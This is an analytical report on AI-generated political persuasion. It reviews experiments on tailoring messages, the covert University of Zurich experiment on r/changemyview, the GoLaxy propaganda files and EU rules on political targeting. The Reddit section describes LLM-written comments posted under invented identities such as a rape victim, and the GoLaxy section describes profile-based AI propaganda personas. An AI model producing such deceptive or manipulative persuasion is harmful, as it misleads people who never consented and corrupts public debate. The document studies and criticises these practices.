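On average, the tailored messages did 1.4 points worse than the untargeted ones. The reported significance level implies a 95% interval of about −3.6 to +0.8 points, so the difference could be due to chance. But on China and NATO, the tailored messages did significantly worse. Support for renewable energy was already so high that no version changed it.

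Comparing messages tailored to the right profile with messages tailored to the wrong one overstates the benefit of tailoring, as it did with the personality-matched advertisements on Facebook. On NATO, messages fitted to the reader's true attributes beat messages fitted to false ones by a significant 4.7 points, but untargeted messages did better than either.

Longer profiles made no clear difference either. Each additional attribute raised the effect by 0.13 points, which was not statistically significant, and no single attribute worked better than the others. Tailored messages persuaded people aged 46 or over more than younger people, but the researchers compared subgroups in six ways, and six such tests have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one significant result by accident.

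### Which facts about a person count

Teeny and Matz, two business-school researchers who study personalised persuasion, objected that GPT-4 had barely personalised its messages in the experiment. They also argued that using simple demographic facts was bound to produce a null result, whereas using detailed psychological profiles might not. They drew on their own study, *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024), which found that ChatGPT's messages had more influence when they matched the recipient's psychological profile, in seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants in total.

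Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agreed that the personalisation was slight and that other methods might work better. They defended using facts such as party, race and age because these strongly shape political attitudes, and because campaigns have this information but rarely have psychological profiles. They added that their experiment measured attitude change directly in a large randomised sample, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited.

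That defence holds for a campaign with a voter file but doesn't cover a company whose chatbot keeps a long record of each user's conversations, which may reveal far more than ten survey answers. It is also doubtful that psychological detail would help, since Perla and colleagues found little benefit in tailoring messages to personality.

### From one message to a conversation

A chatbot can also adapt to what a person says. Argyle and colleagues tested both kinds of adaptation in May 2024, in one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another on political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

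- a generic message
- a message tailored to the person's background and views
- a six-turn conversation in which it put forward arguments
- a six-turn *motivational interview*, in which it asked questions meant to bring out the person's own doubts

The first three had effects of similar size. The motivational interview was often the weakest, and it did not significantly change views on immigration. GPT-4 also received the participant's background for the conversation with arguments, so even tailoring and dialogue together did not clearly beat a single generic message. The researchers calculate that they could have reliably detected differences larger than about 1.5 points.

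Even the generic message was partly targeted, because GPT-4 argued for whichever side the participant opposed. A campaign that mails everyone the same leaflet can't do that. The experiment therefore measured how much it helps to know a person's background when the sender already knows their position on the issue, which is probably the most useful single fact to have.

A smaller experiment seemed to show a large benefit. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 Americans debate either GPT-4 or another participant for ten minutes, on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. The researchers assigned each participant a side at random. In some debates the opponent, human or GPT-4, received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated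 their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

When GPT-4 had the six facts about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81% higher than with a human opponent who had no personal data. Without the facts, GPT-4's advantage over humans was 22% and not statistically significant. Human debaters did no better with the facts than without them.

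These results suggest, but don't establish, that the facts made GPT-4 more persuasive. One version can differ significantly from humans and the other not, even if the two versions don't differ significantly from each other. The original article reported a significant difference between the two versions, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) withdrew that result because of a calculation error. Giving GPT-4 the facts raised the odds by an estimated 48.7%, with a 95% interval from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the facts could have no benefit or could more than double the odds. The study had only 150 debates of each kind, and would have needed about 350 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a true increase of 49%.

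After the correction, GPT-4 still has an advantage over human opponents when it is given facts about the participant. But the human opponents had only three or four minutes for each stage, and many had to defend a view they didn't hold. In every condition except GPT-4 with the facts, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to argue. GPT-4 may therefore have succeeded partly by keeping people from persuading themselves of their assigned position.

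### Personal data compared with better models and prompts

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports experiments large enough to measure a very small benefit from tailoring. They involved 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, talked to a model for nine minutes on average, and rated it again.

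The researchers tried three ways of personalising the conversation. The simplest was to include the participant's initial opinion and written explanation of it in the model's instructions. The second was to train models further on persuasive conversations, about half of which came with the participant's opinion, reasons and nine further facts such as age, party and ideology. The third used a *reward model*, a separate model trained to predict how much a reply will change someone's mind. At each turn, it picked the most promising of at least 12 candidate replies, with or without access to the personal data.

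Personalisation added 0.43 points on average, with a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.64. No method added more than one point. Other changes made much more difference:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Personal data about the participant | 0.43 |
| Reward model, with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
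| Reward model, with open models | 2.32 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message, GPT-4o | 2.94 |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.50 |

The average conversation moved people by 9.4 points, so personal data made it about 5% more persuasive. Switching to the newer GPT-4o would have added eight times as much as the personal data did. Across styles of argument, each additional factual claim was associated with an increase of 0.30 points. By that measure, the personal data added as much as one or two extra claims. The claims did not have to be accurate to persuade people. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

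Two of the eight styles of argument adapted to the listener. In one, the model appealed to the person's core moral values, and in the other, it drew out the person's views before arguing. Both did significantly worse than simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Adapting to someone takes up part of a short conversation, so a model that starts by asking questions has fewer turns left to present evidence.

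Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, studied persuasion about candidates instead of policies. Before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned participants to a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates. In the American experiment, which had more than 2,000 participants, talking to the pro-Harris chatbot for about six minutes moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*). Participants knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, so the effect might differ in a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

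The Polish experiment included a version of the chatbot that did not personalise its arguments. With the standard, personalised version, participants who talked to the chatbot supporting Rafał Trzaskowski were 9.5 points more likely to say they would vote for him than those who talked to the chatbot supporting his rival, Karol Nawrocki. Removing personalisation did not significantly change this effect. This is weak evidence that personalisation was useless, because the 9.5-point estimate has a margin of error of about 5 points. If the non-personalised group was the same size, the margin of error on the difference between the two versions was about 7 points.

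Personalisation did seem to matter for turnout among Trzaskowski's supporters. The standard chatbot raised their stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points, and removing personalisation lowered that effect by 5.2 points, which eliminated it. But removing specific claims lowered it by a similar amount, and Lin and colleagues report no such benefit from personalisation among Nawrocki's supporters. A chatbot that addresses people's own concerns may encourage them to vote for a candidate they already like, but a result found in one of two groups needs replication before a campaign relies on it.

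In Canada, the researchers removed facts and evidence instead. The effect on voting for Pierre Poilievre fell by 6.9 points from 9.8, a drop large enough for an experiment of this size to detect. The effect on voting for Mark Carney did not change significantly.

### Newer models and other persuaders

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with real campaign advertising. In two experiments with 19,145 Americans, seven models discussed either a $15 minimum wage or lower college fees for illegal immigrants. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised support for the immigration policy by an average of 20.3 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The chatbots raised support for the minimum wage by 13.6 points, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video in an earlier study.

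The chatbots' advantage over the videos is not evidence for tailoring. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the videos lasted 30 to 60 seconds, so the chatbots could make more arguments. The researchers did not randomise personalisation. They had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations on ten strategies, including asking about the user's situation and replying to the user's earlier claims, and checked which strategies were associated with larger changes of opinion. Calls to action outside the chat had the strongest association. Chen and colleagues warn that these associations may not be causal. For instance, a person who is open to persuasion may say more about their life, which gives the model more to respond to.

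*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found that models and humans were about equally persuasive. The difference was 0.02 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.09). The search for studies ended in May 2025, before the two large studies in *Science* and *Nature* came out.

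The meta-analysis can't show whether tailoring works, because only one of its seven studies, the debate experiment by Salvi and colleagues, tested it. The researchers included only studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The best tests of tailoring instead compare a model's tailored arguments with its untailored ones. Results also varied widely between studies. A statistical model that included the format, the topic and the language model explained most of this variation and associated conversations with better results than single messages. But with only 12 results, it could easily have fitted noise, as the researchers acknowledge.

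### Why the results look different

Four of the experiments compare tailored and untailored arguments from the same models:

| Format | Participants | Gain from tailoring | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One message, four issues | 8,587 | −1.4 points | −3.6 to +0.8 |
| One message, two issues | 3,681 | No clear gain | Could detect about 1.5 points |
| Ten-minute debate | 900 | +49% in odds | −3% to +128% |
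| Conversation, 707 issues | 76,977 | +0.43 points | +0.22 to +0.64 |

The participants in the second and third rows include people in conditions that did not test tailoring.

All four are compatible with a true gain of about half a point. In the debate experiment, a gain that small would raise the odds by a few per cent, which is just inside the interval. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether tailoring works therefore comes from treating a non-significant result as zero effect, or a significant advantage over humans as a benefit of tailoring.

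Three of the four experiments were too small to detect a gain of half a point. If people's final opinions have a standard deviation of 15 points after adjusting for their initial opinions, an experiment needs about 3,500 people in each group, tailored and untailored, for an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain. For a gain of 0.43 points, it needs about 19,000 in each group, and only the *Science* study came close to that size.

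The effect of tailoring may still differ between formats. When a model sends a single message, the profile is its only source of information about the reader. In a conversation, even a model without a profile can respond to what the person says, so the 0.43 points measure only the additional effect of the profile. This may also help explain the larger estimate in the debate experiment. Participants there argued for a randomly assigned side, so their arguments revealed less about their real views, and the six facts could provide GPT-4 with information that the debate did not.

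It is harder to say how much a model gains from what people reveal in conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message, but a conversation is also longer, contains more claims and demands more attention. To isolate the effect of what people reveal, a study would need a control condition in which the model makes an equally long case over several turns but ignores the replies. Argyle and colleagues found no advantage for conversation, perhaps because their conversations lasted a few minutes at most.

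### Is the audience unimportant, or did the models misjudge it?

The small gains have two plausible explanations. The most persuasive argument for a policy may be much the same for everyone, so knowing the audience adds little. Or the audience may matter, but the models may have used the information about it poorly. Hackenburg and Margetts considered both explanations, and suggested that GPT-4 might represent demographic groups inaccurately, or might reduce each group to its most common view and write messages that its other members find stereotyped.

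GPT-4's tailored messages were less persuasive than its generic ones by 4.7 points on China and 2.8 points on NATO, which is evidence that it used the information about its readers badly. A writer can always ignore such information and send the generic message, so using it well would not make the messages less persuasive. The instructions may be part of the cause, because they required GPT-4 to fit its arguments, tone and style to the reader's attributes without mentioning them.

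Participants also barely noticed the tailoring. They were only 4.3 points more likely to say that a message would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves when it was tailored than when it was untargeted. In the experiments by Argyle and colleagues, tailored and generic messages differed in presentation but made largely the same core arguments. That could mean that GPT-4 failed to find better arguments for particular people, or that no better arguments existed.

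The reward model in the *Science* study is better evidence that the audience matters little. It had learned from 56,283 conversations how people's opinions changed, so it did not depend on a language model's assumptions about what renters or Conservatives want to hear. If the best reply often depended on the person, access to personal data should have improved the reward model's choices considerably, but the gain stayed below one point. However, it could choose only among replies that one model had written under the same instructions. These replies were probably much alike, so it could seldom switch to a completely different argument for a different person.

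The gain that Tappin and colleagues measured suggests that knowing the audience can help more than this. Their method used advertisements that differed widely from one another and measurements of how similar people had reacted to them. GPT-4 had neither. An experiment could give a language model the same measurements and compare its messages with generic ones and with messages tailored from a profile alone. If the measurements helped and the profile alone did not, the problem would be that the models know too little about their audience. If neither helped, the audience probably matters little for that issue.

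The effect of personalisation may also change as models improve. The newest models in these tests of personalisation are GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, which date from early 2025. Chen and colleagues found that the instruction to use facts and evidence, which had worked well in the *Science* study, cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0 but raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 17.4 to 20.3. Because the same method can have opposite effects on different models, the estimate of 0.43 points from personal data may be too low or too high for the models that campaigns use now.

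## The Reddit experiment and the GoLaxy documents

Unlike the participants in those experiments, the audiences in two cases that became public in 2025 had not given consent. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written arguments on a Reddit debating forum, in some cases after a model had guessed the reader's personal traits. A few months later, leaked files showed that the Chinese company GoLaxy was offering clients propaganda based on profiles of the people it was meant to reach.

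### A secret experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that make them change or reconsider their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the Zurich team used its accounts to reply to 1,061 posts with text written by language models. The researchers, who asked to remain anonymous, described the results in a draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

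The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read the poster's earlier contributions and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. In the third condition, a model trained on comments that had earned deltas wrote in the forum's usual style. For each post, the models drafted 16 replies and another model chose one to post.

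| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18.0% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 16.8% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, forum style | 9.0% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2% to 3% |

Personalisation added only 1.2 percentage points. If the three conditions were about equal in size, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points, so the profiles may have helped or hurt somewhat, or made no difference. Detecting a true gain of 1.2 points would take roughly 16,000 posts in each condition, and the researchers had 478 altogether. In the draft, they also reported no test of whether the inferred traits were correct. The result is compatible with the small benefit from personal data that Hackenburg and colleagues measured in their much larger study, but adds little to that evidence.

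The gap between the AI comments and the human ones is far too large to be due to chance, but it is hard to interpret. The researchers randomised posts between AI conditions, not between AI and human authors, and human users chose which posts to answer. The analysis excluded more than half of the 1,061 posts because they were later deleted. If posters who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining ones would exaggerate the models' success. Posters also award deltas publicly, and partly out of courtesy, on a forum where people ask to be contradicted, and nobody checked whether they still held their new views a week later.

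The accounts could also use invented life stories that suited the argument, an advantage honest users lack. According to the moderators' announcement, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The draft's success rates therefore measure the combined effect of arguments and false testimony. The researchers said they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless, so they evidently did not consider these impersonations harmful.

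The researchers also wrote that no user ever said they suspected the comments came from an AI. Reddit removed 21 of the 34 accounts that the team disclosed, according to Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, but it is unclear whether the removals came before or after the disclosure.

### How the forum, Reddit and the university responded

The researchers told the moderators about the experiment, and the moderators announced it to the forum on 26 April 2025. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. The moderators replied that they gladly help researchers who ask first. They pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting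 on anyone who had not consented.

The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on values. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also complained that the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the commission again. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed the commission's recommendations either.

The university at first gave the principal investigator a formal warning but declined to block publication. It told the moderators that the project yielded important insights and that the risks, such as trauma, were minimal. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the project an "improper and highly unethical experiment" and that the company began preparing formal legal demands. By then the university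 said that the results would not be published and that it was investigating how the team had worked. In a second apology, quoted in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the researchers said that the community's reaction had made them regret the discomfort they had caused. They promised not to publish the results and to permanently stop using the data. Outsiders therefore have only the draft and can't recheck its figures.

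Studies without consent are sometimes acceptable. An interview in the Swiss research magazine Horizons lists the usual conditions: the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method would answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data, and research inside a community needs the agreement of whoever runs that community. The Zurich team clearly did not have this agreement. It would also have had trouble showing that no other method would work, at least for personalisation, since several experiments had already compared tailored and untailored arguments on volunteers. A field study can make the same comparison in a more realistic setting, but with 478 posts this one was too small to show whether tailoring makes arguments more persuasive.

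Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, thought the main damage was to the forum itself. People change their minds there partly because they believe they are talking to other people, and after April 2025 they had reason to doubt that.

### What the GoLaxy documents contain

An institute of the state-owned Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal files. Goldstein asked Brett Benson, a political scientist who speaks Mandarin, for help, and Benson was at first very sceptical, according to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*. The two went public in August 2025, and Vanderbilt has since put the files online as Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*. The source was apparently an employee angry about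 pay and working conditions. Most of the pages are undated, and most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

In the files, GoLaxy describes a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects posts from Chinese and Western social media, profiles the people who wrote them, and generates content to influence them. Goldstein and Benson's essay *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), which appeared in the New York Times and The Salt Lake Tribune, says the system fits its content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities, and that AI personas can then engage the person in what looks like a conversation. The company also claims to hold profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress. It planned a project to simulate how target audiences think and speak, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered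 surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab. This plan is the closest the files come to describing synthetic respondents.

Goldstein and Benson concluded that such propaganda was already "operational". The newspaper's own report on the files, The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025), is more careful. It describes three campaigns:

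- In Hong Kong in 2020, GoLaxy tracked some 180,000 Twitter accounts and spread messages that played down opposition to the new national security law.
- During the pandemic, it used fake Facebook accounts to amplify Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies. This seems to have made little difference, and public opposition eventually forced the government to drop those policies.
- Before Taiwan's election of January 2024, it recommended messages that would exploit divisions in Taiwanese opinion.

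None of this shows that GoLaxy persuaded people with AI-written messages fitted to their profiles. The Hong Kong campaign took place more than two years before ChatGPT's release. For Taiwan, the files contain recommendations, and the newspaper could not tell whether GoLaxy used its system to generate and send targeted propaganda automatically. Goldstein and Benson acknowledge that the files include no examples of the personalised conversations. American officials saw no evidence of GoLaxy campaigns in the United States.

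Some evidence comes from outside the files. Former American officials said that spy agencies had confirmed GoLaxy's work for Chinese intelligence. Doublethink Lab found four social media accounts that it is confident GoLaxy ran, partly because company engineers named in the files followed or had befriended two of them. That is far fewer than the headlines about an army of personas suggested. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study of the Chinese industry that monitors and steers public opinion, reports that the fake accounts in the files were at an early stage and that fully autonomous systems still seemed to be mostly in testing. GoLaxy had struggled to create convincing personas on Facebook and was short of money.

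GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, and denied doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said it was an independent business that relied mainly on open data, and called the newspaper's information "misinformation". After the newspaper contacted it, the company began removing references to its national security work from its website. The deletions weaken the denial but don't prove what the system could do. Some of the files are sales material, apparently prepared for senior figures at the Academy, and a company looking for support has the same reason to exaggerate that Cambridge Analytica had. Whether campaigns of this kind change public opinion was still an open question when DiResta published *Production, Persuasion, and Power* in October 2026.

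### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion and manipulation can change a person's mind by the same amount, so measuring a message's effect does not show which of the two it is. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in how people make decisions. Persuasion appeals openly to reasons that a person can weigh. *Deception and manipulation in generative AI* (Tarsney, 2025) instead defines a statement as manipulative if it leads people away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions (roughly, with the relevant facts and enough time to think). It uses a parallel test for beliefs to identify deception. Legal bans on manipulative AI, such as the European Union's, have their own conditions.

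On either account, tailoring a message isn't enough to make it manipulative. A doctor who explains a vaccine differently to a nurse and a bus driver still gives both of them reasons. The pop-up warning that Carrella and colleagues tested made personality-matched ads less hidden, and so less manipulative in the first sense, even though the ads kept most of their advantage.

Many of the Zurich comments gave arguments to people who had asked for them. A good objection to a policy remains good whoever wrote it, and a poster who gave it a delta could still endorse that decision after learning that the author was a program. The comments with invented personal histories are different, because a reader who gives extra weight to a rape survivor's account of sexual violence is relying on the author having lived through it, and would withdraw that weight on learning the truth. Those comments were deceptive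 by Tarsney's test and manipulative by the other, because they exploited a normal trust in first-hand experience. The researchers also hid that they had inferred some posters' age and politics, but a hidden profile becomes manipulation only when the writer uses it to get around the person's judgement. The draft does not report how often that happened. Every condition concealed the use of AI, so even the posters who received generic comments, written without any profile, had not consented.

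GoLaxy's system, as Goldstein and Benson describe it, would be manipulative by design in the first sense, because it combines false identities with content fitted to people's vulnerabilities. Applying the outcome test would require knowing whom the messages reached and what those people then did. Compiling a file on a member of Congress is surveillance, and becomes a step towards manipulation only if somebody uses the file for that purpose.

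### Private trials and contradictory promises

Before language models, a propagandist who wanted to know how people would react to a harmful message had to show it to some of them, and they could complain, leak it or report it to a platform. A simulated trial costs very little and has no participants who could do this. The *Nature* study's test with anti-vaccine posts showed that a model could rank such messages usefully.

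In the Zurich experiment, the models wrote 16 draft replies to each of 1,061 posts, or about 17,000 in total, and only one in 16 was posted. The moderators could inspect the posted replies, but not the rejected drafts or the reasons for rejecting them. If a malicious sender used the same method, investigators who found the final message would have no rejected drafts from which to infer the sender's aim, unless the company providing the model had kept its records.

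Predictions for separate groups can also tempt a candidate to make opposite promises to different voters. Suppose half of an electorate are tenants and half are landlords. A promise to cap rents raises the candidate's support by 5 points among tenants and lowers it by 4 among landlords, while a promise never to cap them lowers support by 5 points among tenants and raises it by 4 among landlords.

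| What the candidate promises | Tenants | Landlords | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cap, publicly | +5 | −4 | +0.5 |
| No cap, publicly | −5 | +4 | −0.5 |
| A cap to tenants, no cap to landlords | +5 | +4 | +4.5 |

Under the formula for the gain from targeting, the two private promises gain 4 points more than the best public one. Groups usually differ little in how they react to a style of argument, but they often want opposite policies, so targeting helps most where it is dishonest. At least one of the promises must be false, and voters who rely on it make a choice they wouldn't endorse if they could see the other leaflet.

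Politicians made contradictory promises long before AI, and a campaign hardly needs a model to learn that tenants like rent caps. A simulation is more useful for finding less obvious conflicts, where a promise pleases one small group but would annoy another. The strategy still depends on each group not finding out what the other was promised. A single screenshot can turn the 4.5 points into a scandal, and many people belong to both audiences, such as a tenant whose parents let out a flat. Neither case involved promises to voters, but the Reddit forum's rules require direct replies to dispute the poster's view. One set of accounts could therefore argue for a policy in one thread and against it in another, and users couldn't know that the same people were behind both.

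### Messages built on stereotypes

A model that writes for a group must rely on assumptions about that group. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) audited messages that three older models wrote to promote either fossil fuels or clean energy. The prompts named the reader's gender and age group. In the main test, they also named an American region and a theme such as patriotism or health. The audit covered 1,320 messages, 440 from each model.

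Islam scored how certain each message sounded by comparing the number of certainty words, such as "will" and "must", with the number of hedges, such as "might" and "could". A message with only certainty words scores 1, and one with only hedges scores −1. A broader index of forcefulness also includes commands and verbs that suggest control.

| Model | Certainty, to women | Certainty, to men | Forcefulness, to women | Forcefulness, to men |
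|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.19 | −0.06 | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.3 | −0.32 | −0.18 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Mistral-Large-2.1 | −0.26 | −0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

All three models hedged significantly more when writing to women. The difference in overall forcefulness was significant for GPT-4o and Llama but not for Mistral, which gave more commands to women than to men. GPT-4o disproportionately used words such as "market", "innovator" and "success" for men, and "warm", "comfort" and "home" for women.

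The evidence for age is weaker. In a smaller test without themes or regions, the odds of words linked to warmth appearing were three to six times as high in messages to people over 65 as in messages to other age groups. But that test had only 48 messages, with four per model for people over 65. Differences in forcefulness by age varied between models.

The audit measured wording, not its effect on readers, and its index is rough. In the printed examples, the words highlighted as forceful verbs include nouns such as "waves" and "trips", and "Shall" in the question "Shall we?" is highlighted as a sign of certainty. A hedged message may also persuade better than a blunt one. Still, nobody asked the models to be less definite with women. A health agency or bank that used them to tailor its letters could therefore give women vaguer advice than men without intending to.

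Stereotyped writing may also fail to persuade, as Hackenburg and Margetts suspected of GPT-4's tailored messages. A sender could notice this by testing messages on real people, but might miss it when testing on synthetic respondents, because simulated women, for example, can reflect the same assumptions about women as the message. Synthetic respondents that exaggerate the differences between groups, as Pew's did, will tend to respond better to messages that also exaggerate them.

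### Picking the winner of a simulation

The winning message in a pre-test on people scores high partly because of luck, and in a simulation partly because of the simulator's errors. The more messages are tested, the larger the error in the winning score can be.

Suppose that the messages' true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, and both follow a bell curve. The simulated and true effects then correlate at 0.45. On average, the winner compares with a typical message like this:

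| Messages simulated | Predicted advantage, in points | True advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 7.2 | 1.4 |

Four-fifths of the winner's apparent advantage is error, however many messages the sender tries. Adding synthetic respondents does not reduce this error, because it comes from the model. Extreme errors may also be more common than a bell curve implies. If a simulator scores a few kinds of odd message far too high, a search through thousands of drafts will tend to find them, and the winner may be worse than one chosen from ten. The Zurich team used a model to choose among 16 drafts but never posted a randomly chosen one for comparison, so its results can't show whether the selection helped.

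This limits what a sender can achieve. A propagandist who expects an effect of 7.2 points and gets 1.4 will waste money. To find out which message works, the propagandist still has to test the most promising ones on people, which brings back the risk of exposure that the simulation had avoided.

It is much less reassuring for the audience. In the example, going from 10 messages to 1,000 still doubles the true advantage, at almost no cost. The score also measures only persuasion. A false claim about a medicine can hurt those who believe it, even if they are far fewer than predicted, and an insulting message that persuades nobody still insults its readers. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (Benson and Goldstein, 2026) makes a similar point about another Chinese company, Geedge Networks, which explored using language models to predict who might become a political threat. The predictions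 may be poor, but the state can still act on them, and the people wrongly flagged then suffer.

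## European Union rules on political targeting and manipulative AI

Three European Union laws can apply to a party that tests messages on synthetic respondents and then sends different messages to different voters, though no EU law deals specifically with such testing. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies when somebody uses data about identifiable people. A 2024 regulation on political advertising applies when somebody prepares or spreads a political message. The AI Act regulates AI systems, mostly according to their purpose.

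### What counts as a political advertisement

*Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) has applied in full since 10 October 2025, according to the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*. It covers messages from parties, candidates, office-holders and other political actors, unless the message is purely private or commercial. It also covers anyone else's message if it is likely and designed to influence an election, a referendum, how people vote or the making of a law, so it would cover a charity's paid advertisement urging parliament to cap rents. It does not cover unpaid personal opinions, ordinary journalism or official information about how to vote.

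The regulation's definition of political advertising includes preparing a message as well as publishing it, so it may cover firms that test slogans. The regulation doesn't restrict what an advertisement can claim, so a correctly labelled advertisement can comply even if it makes a false promise.

### Consent, sensitive data and minors

The strictest rules concern online political advertisements that use personal data to select their audience. They apply when a campaign chooses the audience and when a platform's software looks for the users most likely to respond. The European Union allows this only under three conditions:

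- The organisation that decides how to use the data must have collected it from the people concerned. This excludes data from brokers, which US campaigns use heavily.
- Those people must have given explicit consent to its use for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
- The targeting must not involve profiling with sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation.

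Profiling means using a computer to evaluate or predict something about a person from their data. Under the GDPR alone, sensitive data can be used lawfully with explicit consent, but the ban on profiling with such data for online political targeting applies even with consent. The ban also covers guesses, so a campaign that guesses from someone's reading habits that they are Catholic has used sensitive data, even if the guess is wrong.

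This rules out targeting by party or ideology, two of the characteristics Tappin and colleagues used in their experiment. Targeting by age, gender and location is still allowed with consent. Targeting by personality traits is too, in principle, although a regulator could decide that a score for openness reveals a person's politics.

People who refuse consent must still be able to use the service, without political advertisements. A campaign may not use the data of anyone it knows with reasonable certainty to be at least a year below voting age. Where the voting age is 18, this protects people until they turn 17. The protection is weak on services that don't know their users' ages, because the campaign doesn't have to collect more data to check.

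Parties can still send newsletters to members, former members and subscribers without meeting these conditions, as long as they don't use personal data to decide who gets which version.

### Labels, notices and records

Publishers of paid political advertising, online or on paper, must label each advertisement as political and name its sponsor and any election it concerns. The label must also disclose any targeting based on personal data and direct readers to a notice with details such as the amount paid and its source. For targeted online advertisements, readers must be able to find out which groups the campaign selected and why, what kinds of data it used, and whether an AI system helped to target or deliver the message. Firms that provide advertising services must keep records for seven years.

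These notices may be more useful to journalists and rival parties than to the people targeted, since the pop-up warnings that Carrella and colleagues tested barely reduced the appeal of matched advertisements.

National authorities can fine offenders up to 6% of their annual income or worldwide turnover. Fines for breaking the targeting rules can be as high as the GDPR allows. There is no minimum fine. In *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bressanelli and Bernardi (2026) warn that firms could move to countries with lenient penalties.

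Important details are also unsettled. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2026) is preparing guidelines on targeting for national regulators. Its questions for a March 2026 meeting included how companies distinguish permitted personalisation from prohibited profiling.

### Meta and Google leave the market

During the 2024 European elections, national parties spent about €9 million on more than 30,000 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Meta and Google have since stopped selling political advertising in the EU. Meta's ban began on 6 October 2025, four days before the regulation applied in full. Google argued that the regulation's definition of political advertising covered so many issues that such advertisements would be "difficult to reliably identify at scale". Bressanelli and Bernardi report doubts about this claim, given Google's resources. Banning political advertisements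 doesn't remove the difficulty, because a platform still has to recognise them to reject them.

Two elections in 2026 provide evidence on how well the bans worked. The first is Hungary's parliamentary election in April, which the rights group Civil Liberties Union for Europe monitored for *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026). One organisation launched 183 advertisements on Meta's platforms after the ban and spent at least €200,000. Meta later classified 84% of them as political, but many had already reached large audiences, and the organisation resubmitted some with small changes. A new profile that used a Russian businessman's photograph ran at least 34 advertisements for about €5,000. They reportedly reached at least 6.8 million users. That equals about 70% of Hungary's population, so the figure may count some people more than once.

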